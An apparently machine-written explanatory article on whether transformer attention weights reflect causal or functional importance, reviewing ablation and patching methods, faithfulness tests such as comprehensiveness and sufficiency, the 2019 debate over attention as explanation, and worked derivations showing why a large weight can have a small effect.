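# Whether transformer attention weights indicate causal importance, and how thresholding them selects variables

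## What attention weights are, and what it means for an input to matter

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They set the proportions in which the network mixes information from different parts of its input. At each step there is one number per input and the numbers add up to 1, so many people read them as a measure of how important each input is to the model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and remarked in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Whether attention weights count as evidence about a model's behaviour is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). Some researchers also use the weights to select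 inputs, keeping the words, objects or moments whose weight passes a cut-off and discarding the rest.

### How a head computes its weights

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In other models they may be patches of an image, objects in a scene or steps in a robot's history. For each position in the sequence, the network holds a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head computes an update for one position from the vectors at all the positions available to it.

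The head first multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with every key $k_j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

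$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Exponentials are never negative, so the weights are never negative either. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights of one head at one position add up to 1. If three inputs have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

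Weights are therefore relative. Adding a fourth input with a score of 2 lowers the weight on the original top input from 0.67 to 0.40, although that input has not changed. The weights sum to 1 only across the inputs that a single position attends to. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which uses attention to detect tampered language models, instead adds up the weight a token receives from every position in the text, and that total is not fixed.

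Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel. The 2017 model had six layers in each of its two halves, with eight heads per attention block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model which researchers in this field often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Each position in it can attend to itself and to earlier positions, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 210 weights per head and 30,240 in all. "The attention weight of a word" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify a layer, a head and a position, or a rule for averaging over them. The weight also multiplies a value vector, giving the product $\alpha_{ij} v_j$. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that a score that includes the value vectors predicts the damage from removing tokens better than the weight alone.

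### Three things a large weight might mean

Suppose a model predicts whether it is raining in a town from three inputs: the number of open umbrellas on a street camera, the forecast in the morning paper, and a weather station's record of whether a cold front has arrived. The umbrella count tracks rain almost perfectly, and the model has learned to depend on it.

Setting the umbrella count to zero in the model's input changes the prediction to "dry". The umbrellas therefore have functional importance, meaning that altering them alters the output, but they do not cause rain. The environmental cause is the cold front, which this model does not use. A person asked to underline the relevant evidence might well choose the forecast, which neither causes the rain nor changes the prediction. If a head puts a weight of 0.7 on the forecast, the weight matches that person's choice but is misleading about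 both what the model depends on and what causes the rain. If the 0.7 is on the umbrellas instead, it correctly identifies an input the prediction depends on, but a reader who takes it to show what causes rain will be wrong.

These claims require different experiments. Functional importance can be tested by editing the model's input or an internal activation. Testing for an environmental cause requires changing the world, or knowing the rules of a simulated one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against confusing the two. They write that most methods for scoring inputs measure associations relative to a reference distribution, and that the scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

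Human judgement is a poor test of either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions with them, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answer.

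### Interventions as yardsticks

The usual measure of functional importance is an intervention: change something, run the model again, compare the outputs.

The most direct way to measure an input's importance is to remove it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the importance of token $i$ as $\ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$, the model's score for output $y$ on the full text minus its score with the token replaced by a stand-in for its absence. Choosing the stand-in is difficult because many options give the model text unlike anything in its training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this problem with several of the five methods they compared: deleting the word, setting its vector to zeros, replacing it with a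 blank symbol, averaging over plausible substitutes, and hiding its position from the attention heads. For example, suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words. If the only word is blanked out, the model still returns an answer, but no training example shaped that answer, so it depends largely on chance features such as the random starting values of the parameters. The word's measured importance then depends on them too. Hase, Xie and Bansal addressed this by also training on texts with most words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

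Ablation switches off an internal part of the model, such as an attention head. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into that average plus a deviation specific to the current text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head whose output is nearly the same for every text will therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

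Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one from the same position in the model. If the model's preference shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The prompts share their language, grammar and the kind of fact in question, so patching holds these constant, whereas setting the activation to zero would disturb them all.

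### Why two interventions can disagree

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Changing only how features are removed can reverse their importance ranking, even in a model simple enough to check by hand.

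In the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ matters more by this test. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each input separately, the output moves by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models in general, the scoring method that performs best under zeroing differs from the one that performs best under added noise. When they ranked more than 15 methods on an image classifier, the ranking also depended on how the inputs were altered. Attention-based maps have the same problem. In a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the two strongest methods were Grad-CAM and one that combines attention weights with gradients, and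 which of them led depended on what filled the removed regions.

Correlated inputs add another difficulty. In the rain example, an experimenter could replace the umbrella count with the count from a random day, or with the count expected given the forecast and the cold front. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of replacement give the same result only when the inputs are independent.

The result of patching an activation inside the network depends on whether the copied activation is corrupted or clean. Suppose a component C gives the right answer if either A or B carries the right information. Copying a corrupted activation into A during a normal run changes nothing, because B still carries the right information, so A looks irrelevant. But A looks decisive when a clean activation is copied into it during a corrupted run, because this restores the answer. If C needs both A and B, the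 corrupted activation breaks the answer and the clean one fails to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe copying in a corrupted activation as a test of whether a component is necessary, and copying in a clean one as a test of whether it is sufficient. A component can be either one without being the other. Real transformers contain either/or arrangements, in which "backup" heads take over when an experimenter ablates the head that normally performs the function.

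A component's measured importance can depend heavily on the intervention used. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one attention group and one MLP (the feed-forward part) per layer, and ranked them by their importance for recalling facts. The first layer's MLP ranked ninth under zero ablation but first when its activation was replaced with one from a comparable prompt, which had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", a replacement from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. Wrong information in that component did more harm than no information, so a claim that a component matters is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

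### Faithfulness and its two standard tests

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it fails. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance and that the model has been trained on inputs altered in this way.

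Two tests have become standard for explanations that pick out a set of words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the evidence for each answer, gave them their usual form. Write $m(x)$ for the probability the model gives to its original answer on text $x$, and $r$ for the words the explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

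Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its answer when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words are kept, so lower is better. If a model is 90% sure of its answer with the full input, 30% sure without the selected words and 85% sure with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, so the explanation does well on both.

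The tests need not agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four input features and a full score of 20, and compare explanations that each name two features:

| Features named | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
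|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

The best pair is features 2 and 3 by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness. Neither pair includes feature 1, although removing it alone causes a 12-point drop, far more than removing any other single feature. The features interact, which a list of separate scores cannot show. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists the validation of faithfulness measures as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies.

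### From scores to a set

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a set of inputs, but attention gives a weight to every input, so we need a rule for choosing the set. A threshold keeps every input whose score exceeds a fixed value. Top-M selection keeps the M highest-scoring inputs, whatever their scores.

Either rule can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an input the rule wrongly keeps, and a miss is one it wrongly drops. Precision (P) is the share of kept inputs that belong in the set, recall (R) is the share of inputs belonging in the set that the rule keeps, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose inputs A to E have attention weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and only A, C and D matter.

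| Rule | Keeps | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.15 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weight above 0.08 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Top 2 | A, B | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The weights are the same in every row, and F1 more than doubles between the worst rule and the best. (Since weights sum to 1, a cut-off of 0.15 could never keep more than six inputs, however many mattered.)

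AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well the scores rank true inputs above false ones, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of true inputs kept against the share of false inputs kept as the threshold varies over all values. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true input scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the true input has the higher weight in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A high AUC does not guarantee a good set of selected inputs, because the set also depends on the threshold chosen.

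*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, in order to find the backup heads. This ranking had an AUC of 0.603 when ablation replaced a head's output with zeros and 0.753 when it used averages. Ablating heads in combination raised the AUC to between 0.941 and 0.974, depending on the replacement value.

All these figures require a list of the inputs that truly matter, and the list differs depending on whether it is based on functional importance, environmental causes or human opinion. *ERASER* shows how much this choice affects the results. It scored words by attention, by gradients and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. It compared the scores with human markings using the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to AUC on which random guessing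 scores roughly the share of words that people marked. Of the three methods, attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement against LIME's 0.280, and 0.129 for comprehensiveness against LIME's 0.187. LIME has an advantage on any test that deletes words, since it builds its scores by altering the text, but gradients have no such advantage and also beat attention on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency results were more mixed. The attention in these models was a single layer on top of an older, recurrent type of network, so the results do not carry over directly to transformer heads.

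## The 2019 dispute over text classifiers

Before 2019, researchers often shaded the heavily weighted words in a text and offered the shading as the reason for the model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that attention weights explain a model's answer, which to their knowledge nobody had formally evaluated. Two more papers followed by August of that year, and later work still uses their terms.

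Most of the networks in the dispute were bidirectional LSTMs, not transformers. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, called a state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum of the states into a prediction. In one way these weights are easy to read as explanations, because each text has a single set of them and they act just before the output. They are still hard to interpret, because the state at one word can carry information about every other word in the text.

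### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace used seven binary classification datasets. Two covered sentiment, in single sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB). The other five covered tweets about drug side effects, baseball versus hockey posts, world versus business news, and hospital discharge summaries for diabetes and for type of anaemia. They also used question answering on CNN news stories and on three sets of short artificial stories (bAbI), and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranged from 8 to 2,188 tokens.

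"Attention is not Explanation" compared each word's attention weight with two other scores. The gradient score is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when the word is removed. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

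| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, word-by-word network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

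(Ranges cover the separate averages for each predicted class.)

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word on its own before the attention layer. It was much worse than the recurrent network at question answering but classified about as well, and its weights agreed far better with the gradients. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the recurrent states caused the weaker agreement in the other network. If the state at "waste" also reflects the rest of the review, a weight on that state is not quite a weight on the word.

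Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. But the two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 in Kendall's τ on average, except on SNLI. A long tail of irrelevant words can also lower Kendall's τ, because it counts every pair of words. Jain and Wallace replied that such noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much. They left open whether attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words, which are the only words a threshold would keep.

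### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then kept the states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one negative film review, which the model scored at 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, the median change was similarly small for many texts with one very large weight.

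They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while shifting the predicted probability by at most 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different inputs. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the score stayed at 0.01.

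Predictions that a patient had diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a great deal, and the search found no very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words in the records that are near-certain signs of the disease, so moving weight off them sharply changes the prediction.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

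Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the states that enter the attention layer, and did not examine how those states relate to the words. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. They trained 24 models, six designs on each of four datasets, to sort questions by topic or to predict the ratings of reviews. Some designs attended to words and others to whole sentences.

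In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. The weights still carried some information, because in 8% to 12% of documents removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not, while the reverse was true in 1% to 3%. When removing the random sentence had the larger effect on the output, the two sentences' weights were usually close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost the same.

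Serrano and Smith next removed states one at a time until the decision flipped, using four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. An order that flips the decision sooner identifies a smaller set of states on which the decision depends. The attention order usually flipped the decision sooner than the random order, but often later than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models whose states included some context, the gradient order was the faster of the two on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order was. The gradient order had an advantage because Serrano and Smith computed the gradient with respect to the attention weights, which the test changes.

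Their appendix contains a result that favours attention. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item ranked highest by attention flipped the decision more often than removing only the item ranked highest by gradient. The gradient's overall lead must therefore come mostly from documents that needed several removals. This suggests that, for selecting inputs, attention is better at finding one important item than at finding a complete set.

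The decisions were also hard to flip. In several combinations of model, dataset and order, even among documents whose decision eventually changed, the median document lost all or nearly all of its states before the decision flipped. Decisions flipped much sooner in models where each state reflected only a word and its near neighbours, and sooner still where it reflected the word alone. In the word-alone models, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which matches Jain and Wallace's result for their word-by-word network. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not an optimal way to find what produced a decision.

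### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. They ran four tests of their own on binary LSTM classifiers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models in which every hidden state had the same fixed weight. This lowered F1 by less than one point on the two news datasets, so learning the weights barely improved performance there. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets.

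They then trained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. On SST they varied little. For diabetes records that the model judged negative they varied widely, so a very different set of weights for one of those records is less remarkable than it first seems. (This also means that equally good models can produce quite different shaded texts for the same patient.)

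Their third test replaced Jain and Wallace's search, which had picked new weights separately for each text without any network to compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible. It minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

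where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the adversary and the original, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD is the total difference between the two predictions, halved, and KL is a measure of how far apart the weights are. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart at the expense of matching predictions.

Finally, they took the attention weights from a trained LSTM, froze them, and used them in a small network that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the small network classify text. The table gives F1 scores for both experiments, with the adversary at $\lambda = 0.001$.

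| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Adversary LSTM | Divergence of adversary's weights (maximum 0.69) | Small network, equal weights | Small network, LSTM's weights | Small network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.65 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.58 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.62 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
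| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.62 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasised the last two columns. The ordinary LSTM's weights helped the small network on all four datasets, and beat weights the small network learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words go with which label, so it is not arbitrary.

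This result does not show that the weights are faithful to the LSTM. The small network has no access to context, so it needs weight on words that are informative by themselves. The adversary's states contain context, so it can put its weight on "was" if the state at that word already encodes the review's sentiment. Its weights may then describe its own computation accurately and still be useless to another network.

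The adversary columns also support Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. On IMDB, a properly trained model matched the original's accuracy with attention weights almost as far from the original's as possible. On diabetes, the same pressure to diverge lowered F1 by more than eight points, although a milder adversary, with a divergence of 0.41, lost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their results show that attention is easy to manipulate, but said that Jain and Wallace's search, which treated each text separately, had considerably exaggerated how easy. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a related training method lowers the weight on chosen words even when the model demonstrably relies on them.

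### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from alternative weights can be written out as follows:

1. Attention weights explain a prediction only if the heavily weighted inputs are responsible for it.
2. If those inputs are responsible, moving the weight to other inputs would change the prediction.
3. For many texts, the weight can move to very different inputs with almost no change in the prediction.
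4. So, for those texts, the weights do not explain the prediction.

How much attention weights can change without reducing accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent models with equal weights. Accuracy fell by at most one point on sentiment and topic classification, but by 27 to 50 points on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling the learned weights gave the same contrast. Accuracy fell from 91% to 84% on a sample of film reviews, and from 98% to 24% on bAbI questions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) likewise reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training an adversary did not produce different weights for question answering or sentence inference.

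Vashishth and colleagues went too far in concluding that attention is interpretable wherever the model needs it. A model can depend on its attention weights as a whole even though their sizes rank the individual inputs badly. In question answering, scrambling the weights ruins the answers, yet Jain and Wallace's correlations between weights and gradients were only 0.17 to 0.30, just as poor as on other tasks.

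The premise that shifting attention weight would change the prediction fails when a text contains the same evidence twice. If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, weight can shift from one to the other without changing the prediction. Highlighting "brilliant" would still give a true, if partial, account of the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore argue that attention offers one of possibly several explanations. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this reply and answered that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations, though they granted that some readers would accept one that is sufficient.

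Repeated evidence does not obviously account for the review in which the weight moved from "waste" to "was". The best defence is that the hidden state at "was" encoded the meaning of the whole review. That may well be right, but the weight then describes the hidden state and gives little information about the word at that position. The defence therefore gives up the disputed practice of reading a weight as the importance of a word.

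Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to swapping in new weights after training. The attention layer computes its weights from the states, and all the layers are trained together, so hand-picked weights create a combination that the network might never produce. This is a good reason not to treat such weights as an equally good explanation, and Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that their attention layer might score them as unlikely. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the finding that the output is insensitive to the weights. Changing the weights while holding the states fixed directly tests whether the output depends on them, and for many reviews it hardly does. The objection also does not apply to the trained adversary, which still produced very different weights on IMDB.

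The remaining question is what "explain" means. Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction do no harm if an explanation only has to be plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that Jain and Wallace's demand is well defined if the explanation has to be faithful, and wrote that the adversarial weights should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. The argument from alternative weights refutes the claim that attention weights identify the inputs a prediction depended on. It does not show that the weights are uninformative, and Serrano and Smith's comparison with random removal shows that they carry some information.

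In a later reply, *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to remove the ambiguity by stripping out the component of the weights that has no effect on the attention layer's output. They call the remainder efficient attention. Two sets of weights that produce the same output then have the same efficient version. They confirmed this approximately on four of the 2019 classification datasets, using the 2019 type of network rather than full transformers. However, the efficient weights tend to be close to equal, so shading a text by them would show little difference between words. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but this is incorrect. If three inputs contribute the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, their method turns weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

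### What carries over to transformers

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, present the dispute as the start of a move from looking at attention maps to intervening on models. The 2019 papers were already intervening, but on networks with one attention layer. (Serrano and Smith do not report the "catastrophic failures" after removing low-attention tokens that Kadem and Zheng attribute to them.)

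Jain and Wallace repeated their experiments with the scaled dot product that transformers use and got generally comparable results, so the formula for the weights is not the important difference between their classifiers and transformers. Two reasons for caution apply directly to transformers. Above a transformer's first layer, the vector at each position already mixes information from other positions, as a recurrent state does. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) also points out that different weights can give the same result within a single head, since moving weight between inputs with equal value vectors does not change the head's output.

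Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights in progressively more layers of two transformers, a translation model and BERT, which Google released in 2018. Performance fell substantially on every kind of task, including the classification of single texts, where shuffling had barely affected recurrent models. Transformers evidently need their attention patterns, but shuffling whole layers is too crude to show whether the word with the largest weight matters most.

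Replications of the correlation test on a transformer undermined the test itself. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with several other importance scores on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The average τ between attention and the other scores was low on both, at 0.18 and 0.17 respectively. The other scores agreed with one another at 0.43 on the LSTM but at only 0.11 on DistilBERT. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also found that almost no pair of methods correlated strongly on DistilBERT. Jain and Wallace's case against attention had relied on gradients and leave-one-out scores agreeing with each other while attention disagreed with both. On DistilBERT the other scores barely agreed with each other, so attention's low correlation with them is weak evidence against it. Scoring methods also disagree outside text. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six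 methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies the 2019 approach to models that generate text. The experimenters added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models. At the largest bonus, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model and seemed to get worse in the larger one, while the results in OPT were mixed. More attention to these tokens therefore did not make them more useful. However, the change was small in absolute terms (the average weight in OPT rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131), and each LLaMA result rests on two random seeds. The experimenters also did not check that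 attention had shifted at the longer distances where they tested predictions.

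## Why a large attention weight can have a small effect

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so an input with a large weight can add almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head has three inputs, A, B and C, whose value vectors are single numbers.

| Input | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Shift in output after removing the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
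| A | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | −0.240 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.273 |
| C | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | +0.323 |

Suppose inputs A, B and C have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 0.01, 1 and −3. The output is the weighted sum, 0.007 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.093. To remove an input, we set its weight to zero and rescale the other two weights to sum to 1. Without C, the weights on A and B become 0.78 and 0.22 and the output rises to 0.23, a shift of 0.323. Removing B shifts the output by 0.273, and removing A shifts it by 0.240, so the input with the largest weight has the smallest effect and the input with the smallest weight has the largest.

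In general, removing input $j$ in this way shifts the output $o_i$ by

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(o_i - v_j)$$

The effect of removing an input depends on its attention weight and on how far its value is from the output. If the value equals the output, removing the input doesn't change the output, even if the weight is 0.99.

Almost all of A's effect comes from the rescaling, which more than triples the weights on B and C. Setting A's value to zero without changing the weights moves the output by only 0.007. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a test on language models that avoids rescaling by perturbing the input while reusing the attention weights from the original run. In that test, some of the words with high attention had little effect on the output.

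### How sensitive a head is to one input

Removing an input is a large change. We can find the effect of a small change by differentiating the head's output. Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$, $v_j = W_V x_j$ its value vector, and $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ the score that softmax turns into a weight. We take $j \neq i$, so changing $x_j$ does not change the query $q_i$.

The change reaches the output in two ways. It alters $v_j$, which adds $\alpha_{ij} W_V$ to the derivative. It also alters the score $s_{ij}$, and raising one score takes weight from all the other inputs:

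$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij}), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_{ik}}{\partial s_{ij}} = -\alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ik} \quad (k \neq j)$$

Multiplying each of these by its value vector and adding them up gives $\alpha_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$. The full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij}\left[\,W_V + (v_j - o_i)\,(\nabla_{x_j} s_{ij})^{\top}\right]$$

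The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so a weight near zero implies a small derivative if the bracket is bounded. The bracket is bounded if the query, the value vectors and the learned matrices are. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) proves a related result that, under suitable assumptions, the change in attention's output is at most a constant times the change in its input. A large weight does not guarantee a large derivative, because $W_V$ may map the change in $x_j$ to zero, or the two terms in the bracket may cancel.

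Inputs can also rank differently by the effect of a small change than by the effect of removal. In the example, raising A's value by 0.1 moves the output by 0.07, while the same change to C's value moves it by 0.01. The output is most sensitive to small changes in A's value, yet removing A has the smallest effect.

The derivative describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose an input has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.0025, and the other inputs have values of 0. If a change to the input raises its score by 8, its weight and the output both rise to 0.88. Extrapolating from the derivative would predict a rise of only 0.02. Similarly, a driving model could give a parked car almost no weight and still react strongly when the car pulls out. Dropping low-weight inputs is therefore safer when asking about small changes to the present situation than when asking what would happen in a different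 one.

### Comparison with gradients and LIME

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the same expression for a text classifier with a single attention layer. Post-hoc methods such as gradients and LIME explain a trained model by measuring how its output responds to changes in the input. In this classifier, a final linear layer $W$ turns the heads' outputs into a score, and the gradient contains both $W$ and the value vectors. The gradient also contains the attention weight as a factor. Lopardo and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for the correlation between gradients and weights, but caution that it may not hold in deeper models.

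To make its altered texts, LIME replaces random sets of words with a blank token. For long documents without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues proved that the score LIME gives a word is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W\left(\alpha_j v_j - \alpha'_j v'_j\right)$$

averaged over the heads, where $\alpha'_j$ and $v'_j$ are the weight and value of the blank token in the word's place. A word therefore scores near zero if the blank token would have contributed about the same, however large the word's attention weight is.

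Attention weights leave out $W$ and the value vectors, and they are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate this with a sentiment model applied to the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Both averaging the weights over heads and taking the largest weight from any head ranked "popular" as the most important word. The five post-hoc scores gave different results, and two of them, including LIME, gave "questionable" a negative score.

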